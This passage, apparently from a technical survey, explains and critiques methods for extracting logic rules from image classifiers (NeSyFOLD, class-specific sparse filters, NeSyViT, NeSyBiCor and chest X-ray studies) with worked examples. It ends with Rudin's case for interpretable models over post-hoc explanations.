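The two road networks were right on 87.5% and 89.5% of the images, so they could disagree on as many as 23%. The new rules disagree with the retrained network on 10%, so in the worst case they would disagree with the original network on 33%, compared with 18% for the rules extracted directly from it. But if the two networks disagree on fewer than 7.5% of the images, the new rules must match the original network more often than the rules extracted directly from it do. Kasioumis and colleagues don't report how often the two networks disagree, though running both on the same test images would show it.

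This matters less when NeSyFOLD's rules are part of the classifier, because nobody then has to explain the original network. The important question is whether the new classifier is accurate enough.

Even if the two networks agreed closely, their kernels could still differ. Retraining turned the kernel that had responded to trees, roads and cyclists into a tree kernel, so a rule with the atom "trees" can be correct for the retrained network but omit that cyclists activated the same kernel in the original. If the original network sometimes mistook a group of cyclists for a forest, the new rules would not help explain why.

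## Training kernels to be nearly true or false before extraction

Elite BackProp leaves fewer kernels to binarise, but their responses are no closer to true or false. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025), Padalkar, Lee, Wei and Gupta consider this the root cause of the extracted rules' lower accuracy. They argue that ordinary training adjusts kernels to pass graded numbers to the dense layers, and that extraction then converts those numbers to true or false without the kernels having been trained for it. Their remedy is a loss that moves each activation norm well away from its threshold during training.

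### A target for every kernel

The method assigns K kernels in the last convolutional layer to each class. K was 5 for tasks with two or three classes and 20 for the ten types of room and the traffic signs. Each kernel's norms and threshold come from NeSyFOLD's formulas. For each image and kernel, the method then calculates

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − threshold))

This is the sigmoid function. It equals 0.5 when the norm is at the threshold, and it approaches 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The target t is 1 if the kernel belongs to the image's class and 0 if it doesn't. The new loss is the average, over all images and kernels, of

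−[ t × log s + (1 − t) × log(1 − s) ]

Training minimises the usual classification loss plus five times this average. Suppose a photograph of a bathroom goes through a layer with three kernels, and only kernel A belongs to bathrooms:

| Kernel | Norm | Threshold | s | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.31 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 3.05 |

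The average is 1.16, so this image adds 5.8 to the total loss. Most of that comes from kernel C, which responds strongly to a class it doesn't belong to. The gradient for each norm is proportional to s − t, so training lowers C's response a lot, raises A's somewhat and lowers B's slightly. If all three norms end up 4 units from their thresholds on the correct side, the average falls to 0.018.

To extract rules, the method rounds s to 0 or 1. This is the same test that NeSyFOLD uses, because s is above 0.5 exactly when the norm is above the threshold. But after this training, fewer norms should lie close to the threshold, where a small change in the image flips the atom.

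The loss is also stricter than Elite BackProp's, which only exempts a class's elite kernels from a penalty. Here, a kernel assigned to the bathroom class adds to the loss whenever it is inactive on an image of a bathroom.

The scale of the norms is worth checking in any reimplementation, because the sigmoid takes the difference between the norm and the threshold without rescaling it. A norm cannot be negative, so a kernel with a threshold of 0.5 can never have an s below about 0.38, even if it doesn't respond at all.

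### Five training strategies

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues tested the loss on the seven data sets from the NeSyFOLD experiments, with a VGG16 already trained on ImageNet and 100 further passes through the data. They compared five strategies, which have descriptive names here:

- **Late start** trains for 50 passes without the new loss, assigns each class the kernels that respond to it most, and adds the loss for the other 50.
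- **Chosen kernels** assigns each class its most active kernels in the ImageNet network and uses the loss from the beginning.
- **Random kernels** does the same with kernels picked at random.
- **No classification loss** uses random kernels and trains on the new loss alone.
- **No thresholds** uses random kernels and applies the sigmoid directly to the norm.

The table gives averages over the seven data sets, with NeSyFOLD on networks trained with Elite BackProp as the baseline.

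| Strategy | Rule accuracy | Rule-set size | CNN accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| Late start | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
| Chosen kernels | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
| Random kernels | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| No classification loss | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| No thresholds | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

With random kernels, the rules are about 9 points more accurate than the baseline and less than half as long. The CNN is as accurate as before, so the gap between the rules and the CNN shrinks from 12 points to 3.

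Without the thresholds, s is never below 0.5, because a norm is never negative. Rounding therefore makes an atom true unless the kernel's feature map is completely empty. The rules are still 94% accurate for two classes, but for ten types of room they are 8% accurate, which is worse than guessing.

The averages hide large differences between data sets:

| Classes | CNN accuracy | Rule accuracy, random kernels | Fidelity, random kernels | Size, random kernels | Rule accuracy, chosen kernels | Size, chosen kernels |
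|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 98% | 98% | 5 | 96% | 5 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 95% | 95% | 7 | 92% | 11 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 97% | 97% | 7 | 94% | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 88% | 89% | 89% | 18 | 85% | 18 |
| Five types of room | 85% | 75% | 75% | 8 | 78% | 22 |
| Ten types of room | 69% | 61% | 63% | 29 | 63% | 35 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 95% | 95% | 43 | 91% | 67 |

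The CNN column is for the networks with random kernels. With two or three classes, the rules beat the CNN by a point. They fall 10 points short with five types of room and 8 points short with ten. The result for ten types is still well above the baseline's 44%, but the rules and the network classify 37% of the images differently, so the rules can't be relied on to explain the network's decisions.

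More data could account for part of the ten-room gain, but doesn't seem to explain it alone. The new experiments used the whole training set, whereas Padalkar and colleagues had learned the baseline's rules for this data set from only the images the CNN classified most confidently. But the late start also used the whole set, and its rules were no better than the baseline's, at 44%.

Random kernels do surprisingly well. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues suggest that kernels shaped by ordinary training are a poor starting point for the new loss, so choosing the most active ones may not help. Another possible reason is that the classes' sets of most active kernels overlap. The method picks each set separately, so a kernel that responds strongly to all indoor scenes could be assigned to bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. If two classes had the same kernels, the loss would train the layer to respond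 identically to both. Random assignment mostly avoids overlap when there are few classes. The researchers don't report how much the chosen sets overlapped, though counting the shared kernels would be easy.

Random kernels are only one percentage point more accurate on average than chosen kernels, and chosen kernels do better on both of the harder room tasks. The clearer advantage of random kernels is that they produce smaller rule sets. The late start's poor results are weaker evidence against choosing kernels by activation, because those networks were trained for only half as many passes with the new loss.

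The smaller gap is consistent with binarisation being the root cause but does not confirm it, because the loss has two effects. It moves norms away from their thresholds, and it uses the class labels to decide the direction. Rules would probably become more accurate if kernels separated the classes better, even if their responses stayed graded. None of the five strategies tests the two effects separately.

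### Accurate rules for a network that cannot classify

Without the classification loss, nothing trains the dense layers, so the CNN is only as accurate as guessing, at 50% with two classes, 33% with three and 10% with ten. The rules bypass the dense layers and classify 79% of images correctly on average. Their answers match the CNN's on only 24% of images, roughly the rate expected by chance.

This is a real case of accuracy without fidelity, like the invented tree rules at the start. The tree rules misdescribed a network that relied on cars, but here the output layer has learned nothing that rules could describe. Someone who saw only the 79% accuracy might easily mistake the rules for a decent explanation of the CNN.

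The rules are still a usable classifier, and Padalkar, Lee and colleagues describe the result as a stand-alone model. They recommend it when a small rule set matters most, and chosen or random kernels when fidelity matters. If the rules make the decisions, the dense layers can be removed, so their answers don't matter. Even then, there is little reason to drop the classification loss, because keeping it makes the rules 8 points more accurate and adds only about three antecedents. For the traffic signs, keeping it makes the rules 5 points more accurate without making them longer.

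### A toilet kernel or a bathroom kernel?

The success without a classification loss also raises a doubt about what the kernels mean. A kernel that belongs only to bathrooms has a target of 1 on every bathroom image and 0 on every other image. For this kernel, the new loss is therefore the standard loss for training a yes-or-no bathroom classifier, with the norm as its score.

In the three-room task, kernel 145 is one of the kernels in the bathroom rules. If the training succeeds completely, it becomes a bathroom detector. The rule "kernel 145, so bathroom" would then be accurate but almost circular, like the rule about the plane kernel, because the convolutional layers would already have made the decision. The rules would be short and faithful because they would have little left to decide. All the evidence that a reader wants to know about would be combined in those layers, which would be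 as opaque as before.

Most kernels in the small tasks are in this position. With three classes and five random kernels for each, there is an 86% chance that no kernel belongs to two classes. But the traffic sign task has 43 classes with 20 kernels each, which makes 860 assignments across a layer of 512 kernels, so the average kernel belongs to 1.7 classes. Still, the final rules for the signs have 43 antecedents, or one per class.

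The loss also penalises kernels for being clean object detectors. Suppose 60 of 100 bathroom photographs show a toilet. A perfect toilet kernel, always 4 units from its threshold, has a loss of 0.018 on those 60 photographs and 4.018 on the other 40, for an average of 1.62. A kernel that also responds to sinks and bathtubs, and so covers all 100, has an average of 0.018. Training therefore favours kernels that respond to a mixture of everything that distinguishes bathrooms. Such a kernel would be polysemantic but named after an object, and the name would hide the class information in it, much as concept leakage does. Nothing in the loss encourages a class's five kernels to detect different objects, because all five have the same targets.

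Padalkar, Lee and colleagues use activation maps as evidence that the kernels learn concepts. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, they took the first non-negated kernel in each class's first rule and looked at the three images that activated it most. The bathroom kernel responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom kernel to beds, and the kitchen kernel to stoves and cabinets. The kernels responded to these objects even without the classification loss.

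These maps count against the most extreme version of the worry, because the kernels respond to sensible objects rather than to the whole room or some accident of the photographs. Seeing that the bathroom kernel is active on the toilet is also useful for understanding a single decision. But the maps show only the three strongest responses of one kernel per class, on one data set. A bathroom detector would also respond to toilets, since they are excellent evidence of a bathroom. The pairs "toilets and sinks" and "stoves and cabinets" are what we would expect from kernels that mix a room's typical objects. The kernel that responds to beds could be detecting either beds or bedrooms, because nearly every bedroom has a bed.

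To tell the two apart, we need images that show the object without the class, or the class without the object. A toilet kernel should be inactive on a bathroom photograph that shows only a bathtub, and active on a toilet in a shop window. An intervention like the one in *VisionLogic* would also help. If we blurred the toilet and the kernel stayed active because of the sink and the tiles, "toilet" would be the wrong name for it.

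It might seem that class detectors are simply how networks classify images, in which case the rules would at least describe something natural. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by training networks for or against class selectivity. They measured a kernel's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is its average response to the class that activates it most and r is its average response to the other classes. A kernel with averages of 9 and 1 scores 0.8, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0. They added this measure, averaged over the convolutional layers, to the loss.

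Making the kernels less selective for particular classes raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by more than two points on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about two points when selectivity fell almost to zero. Making the kernels more selective significantly reduced accuracy in every network tested. Networks can evidently classify well without class-selective kernels. The experiments in *VisionLogic* also showed that ordinary networks share some features across hundreds of classes. A rule set built on class-specific kernels therefore describes a solution that the special training imposed, and an ordinary network may work quite differently.

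The networks trained with the binarising loss nevertheless kept their accuracy, probably in part because they had many kernels and few classes to separate. The loss also applies only to the last convolutional layer, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Leavitt and Morcos got similar results even when they restricted their own loss to the first or last three layers. Nobody has tried the binarising loss on hundreds of classes, where accuracy would be more likely to drop.

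### A near-binary layer for vision transformers

The binarising loss works only on kernels, which many newer image classifiers don't have. A vision transformer cuts a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and represents each patch as a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with information from all the others. An additional vector summarises the whole image, and a final layer calculates the class from that vector.

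Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced that final layer with one designed for rules, which they call the sparse concept layer. In their method, NeSyViT, this layer passes the 768 numbers of the summary to 128 units, each with a sigmoid that keeps its output between 0 and 1. After training, they round the outputs to true or false and give the resulting table to FOLD-SE-M, the rule learner in NeSyFOLD.

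Unlike the loss for CNNs, NeSyViT doesn't assign units to classes in advance. It combines three losses, none of which is the usual classification loss:

- A contrastive loss makes the outputs similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes.
- An entropy loss pushes each output towards 0 or 1. It is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.20 for an output of 0.95.
- A sparsity loss, the average of all the outputs, keeps most units inactive.

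The contrastive loss compares each image i with the others in its batch, the small group of images that the network processes together:

−log[ e^(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ e^(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is the list of 128 outputs for image i, rescaled to length 1. The letter p stands for another image of the same class, and a runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss averages this over every choice of p. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes similar from dissimilar images. Suppose τ is 0.5, and an image of a bathroom has a similarity of 0.9 to another bathroom and 0.1 to each of two bedrooms. The loss is then 0.34, whereas it would be 1.10 if all three similarities were equal.

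Padalkar and Gupta tested the method on the same seven data sets, with five runs on each:

| Classes | Ordinary transformer | NeSyViT rules | Rule-set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| Five types of room | 90% | 98% | 5 |
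| Ten types of room | 76% | 94% | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 51 |
| Average | 93% | 98% | 12 |

The rules beat the ordinary transformer on every data set except the traffic signs. On ten types of room, where every earlier method had failed, they gain 18 points with only 14 antecedents.

This gain must come from the retrained transformer, not the rules, which take only the rounded outputs of the 128 units as input. A fairer comparison would add an ordinary classification layer to a transformer trained with the same three losses. That model might do as well or better. Padalkar and Gupta don't report this comparison or the effect of removing each loss in turn.

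For the traffic signs, the contrastive loss had a weight of 4 and the other two losses had weights of only 0.001 each, and the rules still scored within a point of the ordinary transformer. On that data set at least, separating the classes seems to have mattered much more than explicitly pushing outputs towards 0 and 1.

Their comparison with NeSyFOLD also needs a correction. They report that NeSyFOLD's rules are on average 10.14 points less accurate than the CNN, but this number is the difference between the rules' fidelity and the CNN's accuracy. The rule accuracies that Padalkar and colleagues published give an average loss of 12.3 points. NeSyViT's advantage is therefore slightly larger than reported, although NeSyViT also benefits from a different type of network.

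NeSyViT removes the transformer's classification layer before training, so its rules are the only classifier, as they effectively were for the CNN trained without a classification loss. Sawant and Krejčí describe NeSyViT's rules as approximating an already trained network, but there are no original decisions to approximate, so fidelity does not apply to them.

### When the units form a code

NeSyViT labels its units with NeSyFOLD's labelling algorithm, using attention heatmaps in place of feature maps. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that the labels can be misleading. Of the three units they examined for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, one consistently responded to beds and two responded to mixed features. They attribute this to the transformer, in which every patch can influence every other.

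The training may be just as much a cause. The contrastive loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same outputs. A unit for fireplaces would be active for some images of living rooms and inactive for others, so the loss penalizes it. The worry about circularity therefore applies to NeSyViT too, even though nobody assigned its units to classes.

The published rules support this. For the three kinds of road, they are:

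1. desert road if field, grass or desert
2. street if food cart
3. forest road if not building

The rules classify an image as a street only if the "food cart" unit is active. They are 99% accurate on three equally common classes, so even if every mistake were on a street, the unit would have to be active on about 97% of streets. Far fewer streets than that have food carts, so "street" would be a better name for the unit. Similarly, the only rule for living rooms in the five-room task requires a "fireplace" unit to be active.

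With ten types of room, some units don't stand for a class either. The algorithm named unit 14 "bed1" and unit 83 "bed2". The rules classify an image as a bedroom if unit 14 is active and unit 83 is not. A later rule assigns "home office" if unit 14 is active, but because the bedroom rule is checked first, this applies only when unit 83 is also active. The last rule assigns "waiting room" if unit 83 is active and a "bathtub" unit is not, and it only reaches images on which unit 14 is inactive.

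The two units work like a two-digit code, with 10 for bedroom, 11 for home office and 01 for waiting room. Such a code can be very accurate, and it needs few antecedents because combinations of units can distinguish more classes than single units can. But neither digit has to correspond to anything visible in the photograph, so someone who trusted the units' names could wrongly conclude that the model recognises home offices by their beds.

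## Using extracted rules to correct the network

Extracted rules can show that a network relies on something it shouldn't, as the car rules did in the ten-image example. Someone can then retrain the network to stop using it and extract the rules again to see what changed. In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues built this loop around NeSyFOLD and called it NeSyBiCor.

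### From a marked concept to a penalty

The loop starts with a labelled rule set. For a VGG16 trained to tell desert roads from streets, one rule assigned "desert road" if a sky kernel was active. A person then marks which concepts should and should not count towards each class. The researchers chose these by hand:

| Class | Desired | Undesired |
|---|---|---|
| Street | buildings | trees, sky |
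| Highway | roads | trees, sky |
| Driveway | houses | buildings, sky |
| Forest road | trees | buildings, sky |
| Desert road | sand, ground, desert | buildings, sky |
| Kitchen | sinks, stoves, worktops | cabinets, walls |
| Bedroom | beds | floors, walls |
| Bathroom | toilets, sinks | floors, walls |

These are judgements about what ought to matter. The researchers did not test whether cabinets, for example, are a misleading clue to kitchens.

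Next, the method turns each concept into a list of numbers. For sky, it takes every kernel that has "sky" in its name and counts in favour of desert roads. It averages each kernel's feature maps over the 10 training images that activate the kernel most, and then averages the results across the kernels. The network trains for another 50 passes through the data with an extra term in its loss. Padalkar and colleagues define this term as

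Σ_images Σ_kernels [ λ_B × Σ_b cos(r, r_b) − λ_G × Σ_g cos(r, r_g) ]

Here r is a kernel's feature map for one image, r_b is the average map for an undesired concept, r_g is the average map for a desired one, and cos is cosine similarity. λ_B is 0.05 and λ_G is 0.001, so avoiding undesired concepts counts 50 times as much as learning desired ones. Every five passes, the method extracts new rules and updates the average maps, because the network may have switched from relying on clear skies to relying on cloudy ones.

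In VGG16, each of these maps has 196 numbers, one for each position in the image. The sky map therefore records where the sky kernels respond, but not what they respond to. Suppose the maps are only 2×2 and the average sky map has 4, 4 in the top row and 0, 0 in the bottom row:

| Kernel | Top row | Bottom row | Similarity to sky map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Treetops | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 1 |
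| Ground | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| Sky and road | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.71 |

The treetop kernel gets the full penalty just because treetops are also at the top of the picture. The last kernel responds to the sky as strongly as the first but gets a smaller penalty because it also responds to the road. The loss could therefore encourage mixed kernels.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between classes, although buildings are a desired concept for the street class and an undesired one for the desert road class. Anyone who reimplements it has to decide whether to apply a class's concepts only to images of that class.

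### The rules before and after

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, each with two or three classes from the Places collection, with 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images per class. The last two columns give the share of training images that the rules classified using an undesired concept.

| Classes | Rule accuracy before | After | Fidelity before | After | Size before | After | Undesired before | After |
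|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92% | 93% | 92% | 88% | 23 | 6 | 11% | 0% |
| Desert road, street | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 10 | 4 | 46% | 0% |
| Desert road, highway | 86% | 86% | 91% | 77% | 27 | 6 | 46% | 36% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86% | 78% | 87% | 74% | 41 | 11 | 66% | 47% |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 23 | 9 | 36% | 1% |
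| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 51 | 24 | 67% | 29% |
| Average | 89% | 87% | 90% | 83% | 29 | 10 | 45% | 19% |

The rule sets shrank by about two thirds with little loss of accuracy, except on two of the three-class tasks. But fidelity fell on all six tasks, so the new rules describe the retrained network less well than the old rules described the original. The researchers don't report the retrained network's accuracy, which anyone who wanted to use it would need to know. They also don't compare it with a network trained for 50 more passes without the penalty.

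One of the bathroom rules shows what a correction looks like. In the task with three rooms, the original rules included

bathroom if sink1_toilet1_wall4

and the corrected rules include

bathroom if sink1_toilet1

The wall has gone, as intended. However, a slight change in the kernel can be enough to remove a word from its name. With a margin of 0.1 and a top score of 0.35 for "sink", "wall" is part of the name at 0.26 and missing at 0.24. The next bathroom rule in the corrected set is

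bathroom if not bed1 and not ab2

ab2 if not wall1 and not wall3

The exception ab2 applies when both wall kernels are inactive, so the rule classifies an image as a bathroom if bed1 is inactive and at least one wall kernel is active. The undesired concept is still in the rule, but a reader could easily miss it because it is expressed as a double negative.

Other corrections went wrong more visibly. When the classes were desert roads, driveways and highways, one corrected rule was "desert road if sky2", although sky had appeared only in the exceptions to the original desert road rules. When the classes were desert roads and highways, the first corrected rule was "highway if trees2", although trees were undesired for highways. Another assigned "highway" if a road kernel was inactive.

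The best result was for desert roads and streets. The sky kernel disappeared from the rules, and the only remaining kernel that counted in favour of desert roads responded to ground and road. The corrected rules use only four of the layer's 512 kernels and give no information about the other 508, so they don't support Padalkar and colleagues' conclusion that few or none of the network's kernels still represent sky or buildings.

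### A grey kernel in chest X-rays

A misleading clue can be harder to spot in a medical image than sky in a picture of a desert. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained VGG16 networks with Elite BackProp to tell healthy chest X-rays from those of people with COVID-19. They used ERIC to extract rules with at most three conditions each. The rules were 98.6% accurate on average, the same as the networks, and their fidelity was 99.7%.

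To name the kernels, the researchers averaged each kernel's feature maps over the 10 images with the highest norms and grouped the averages by region of the chest. This is possible because every X-ray shows the chest from the front. They put kernels without a clear region in a group called "redundant". One rule read:

¬MC ∧ NY ∧ ¬ET → COVID-19

An active NY means haziness around the lower spine, and an inactive ET means haziness at the outer edges of the lungs. MC came from the redundant group and was unrelated to the lungs. It was active on sharp images with a black background and inactive on greyer ones. The COVID-19 images came from one collection and the healthy ones from another, so the greyness probably reflected the image's source. The difference remained even after the researchers adjusted the contrast of all the images.

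The rules successfully revealed this problem, which was not apparent from accuracy or fidelity because both were close to 100%. Ngan and colleagues recommend an intervention to stop the network from relying on MC, but did not carry one out.

Setting all the redundant kernels to zero hardly changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks. However, other kernels could also have learned differences between the two collections. The test images came from the same collections, so accuracy would have stayed high even if the networks still relied on those differences. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks never needed the greyness.

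### Changing the rules with a clinician

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) acted on the rules they extracted from a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They used 400 X-rays for training and 80 for validation, half of them healthy. A separate model, trained on X-rays with marked anatomy, located nine regions of the chest. They linked a kernel to a region if the two overlapped with an IoU above 0.5 on more than 70% of the images.

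The first rule set used five kernels. One responded to the upper middle of the chest, one to the outline of the heart and two to the right collarbone, and the fifth matched no region. An experienced medical professional could not connect the last three to pleural effusion. The researchers replaced them with two kernels for the hilar regions, where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. They also tried a different heart kernel in the new rules. The table shows sensitivity, the share of effusions recognised, and specificity, the share of healthy X-rays recognised.

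| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | not applicable |
| Original rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules after the review | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Same, with another heart kernel | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

The new rules performed as well as the old ones, but they were probably tested on images the network had already seen. With 40 validation images per class, sensitivity and specificity can change only in steps of 2.5 points, so 93.0% and 96.5% must come from a larger set. Both values are possible with the 200 training images per class, where each X-ray changes the result by half a point.

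The review changed the rules but not the network, so if the network relied on the collarbone before, it still does. The original and reviewed rule sets share only two kernels, yet both agree with the network on at least 97% of images, so we can't infer from high fidelity which of these kernels the network depends on. The reviewed rules can replace the network as a classifier that doesn't use the collarbone kernels, but as an explanation of the network, they may just be the version a doctor finds more acceptable.

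Ngan and colleagues also switched off groups of kernels inside the network. The full network was 96.2% accurate, compared with 94.3% when it used only the 19% of kernels that matched a region and 93.0% when it used only the other 81%. Either group alone holds nearly enough information to match the full network's accuracy, so removing a few suspicious kernels may change very little.

A rule set built from kernels that almost never matched a region did far worse, with a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 64.0%. The selection was stricter than for the 81% figure, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the network can predict well by combining many responses, even when a few true-or-false atoms aren't enough for a good prediction.

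### Training the changes into a network

Later work by the same group tries to put the edited rules back into a network. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) extract rules from a trained "teacher" network, let experts edit them, and train the edited rules into a network. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) extend this to several teachers. They train a simpler "student" network on the data and on rule sets that can come from different networks and experts, then extract rules from the student for the experts to compare.

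The student may learn the same bad clue from the same data. If the edited rules and the greyness of an X-ray lead to the same answer on every training image, training the student to copy the rules' answers does not penalize it for relying on the greyness.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez) lets users question a CNN with logical formulas about named concepts. Each formula has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Users can also add formulas as constraints, and further training raises their degree of truth. Earlier experiments with this approach on income, credit and criminal reoffending data improved fairness without making predictions worse. Fairness measures compare the model's decisions for different groups of people, so they test its behaviour and not just its explanation. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, people write their assumptions about the bias as a logic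 program that guides training, so the method needs no extracted rules.

### Testing whether a correction worked

An atom can disappear from the rules while the network keeps using the same information. Suppose a sky kernel has a norm of 8 on desert roads and 2 on streets, with equally many images of each. NeSyFOLD's threshold is 5.1, so the kernel is active only on desert roads and a rule can use it to separate the classes. Suppose that after retraining, five other kernels each have a norm of 4.5 on desert roads and 3.5 on streets. Their thresholds are 2.75, so all five are active on every image and no rule can use them to separate the classes. But the dense layers receive the graded responses and can add them up. The sum of the five norms differs by 5 between the classes, compared with 6 for the original kernel's norm.

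One way to find out is to remove the concept from the images, much as in the grass test for kernel names. For the desert roads, we could replace the sky and count how often the network changes its answer, then do the same for an equally large area of something else. We would run both tests before and after the correction. If replacing the sky changes 40% of the original network's answers and replacing the other area changes 5%, the original network depends on the sky. After a successful correction, the two percentages should be about the same. This test works no matter which kernels carry the information.

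The other way is to use images in which the misleading link doesn't hold, such as streets under a wide sky and desert roads photographed with almost no sky. Accuracy on these images should be reported separately, because if 95% of an ordinary test set follows the link, a network that relies on it completely can still score 95%. A successful correction should raise accuracy on the unusual images, even if it lowers accuracy slightly on the rest.

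Padalkar and colleagues ran neither test. They suggest that a corrected network might do better on photographs from another source, but they tested it only on images from Places. The two X-ray studies didn't run these tests either. Switching off a kernel shows whether the network needs it, but not whether the network still uses the clue.

*Right for the Right Concept* (2020) comes closer with a different kind of model, which explains its decisions in terms of concepts such as colour. A user noticed that the model relied on objects being grey and added a rule that grey is irrelevant to every class. Accuracy on test images rose substantially for the affected class and slightly overall. Grey must have been a less reliable clue in the test images than in the training images, since ignoring it improved accuracy.

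The COVID-19 networks need a similar test, with healthy and infected patients X-rayed on the same machines. If accuracy falls far below 98.6%, the networks were probably recognising where the images came from, whether or not a grey kernel appeared in the rules.

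## Deciding whether to explain the existing network or train another

Retraining a network to correct it, or to shorten its rules, leaves the old network unexplained. Anyone who has to justify a network's decisions therefore has to choose between explaining the network they have and replacing it with one that people can understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for replacing it. Rudin helped to design both ProtoPNet and concept whitening, and the argument has three premises:

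1. A separate explanation of a model cannot always agree with the model.
2. Nobody should trust an explanation that is sometimes wrong when the stakes are high, as in parole or medicine.
3. An interpretable model that is about as accurate often exists.

### Must a separate explanation be wrong?

Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust it.

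For extracted rules, the user can at least tell when the classes differ, because it is easy to run both the rules and the network on every image. With a fidelity of 85% on 10,000 images, the rules give a different class from the network on

10,000 × (1 − 0.85) = 1,500

of them. The rules cannot explain those 1,500 decisions, but an auditor can list them and examine them in some other way.

The remaining 8,500 are the harder problem, because two classifiers can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of software that predicts whether someone will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a rule that predicts arrest because a person is black could match the model's outputs well and still misdescribe how it works. The two rule sets for pleural effusion had the same problem, since both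 matched the network closely but used mostly different kernels.

This example also weakens Rudin's first premise. Rules could match every output of a network without performing the same calculation. Such rules could be used for future decisions, but they might not explain why the network flagged a patient last year.

The premise also doesn't cover every post-hoc method. DUNE's split of a unit and Boubekki and Clemmensen's reading of the final layer both reproduce the network's output exactly, but they leave open what the parts mean. Rudin makes a similar complaint about heatmaps. For one photograph of a husky, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same, so they showed which part of the image the network used but not how it used it.

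Rudin suggests calling approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That seems a fair name for a rule set with 85% fidelity.

### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but most of the evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project on New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing them significantly improved the predictions.

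Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with close to the best possible accuracy. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. This is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular task, and Rudin acknowledges that finding it can be computationally hard.

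For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage and points to prototype networks as a way to keep it. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's experiments, the prototype network ProtoPNet and an ordinary CNN both classified 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly. On STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, ProtoPNet reached 72.7% and the ordinary CNN 86.1%. A classifier they built from cluster centres after training reached 85.6%, so ProtoPNet's particular design or training caused much of the loss. Networks trained for object parts have gained accuracy on some tasks and lost it on others.

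Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that companies assessing loans or insurance risks usually lack the staff to develop their own interpretable models. These companies can choose between an uncompetitive simple decision tree and a competitive off-the-shelf network. Rudin argues, however, that in high-stakes decisions, extra work by analysts costs less than a flawed model. She also proposes that regulators ban black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such laws might change what companies sell, but they wouldn't help explain the networks already in use.

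### Interpretable designs need checking too

Madsen and colleagues also object that most interpretable networks are only partly interpretable. They give the example of ProtoPNet, whose convolutional layers are opaque. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Ji and colleagues likewise caution that a separate structure for showing each feature's contribution doesn't guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, because its values may encode spurious correlations.

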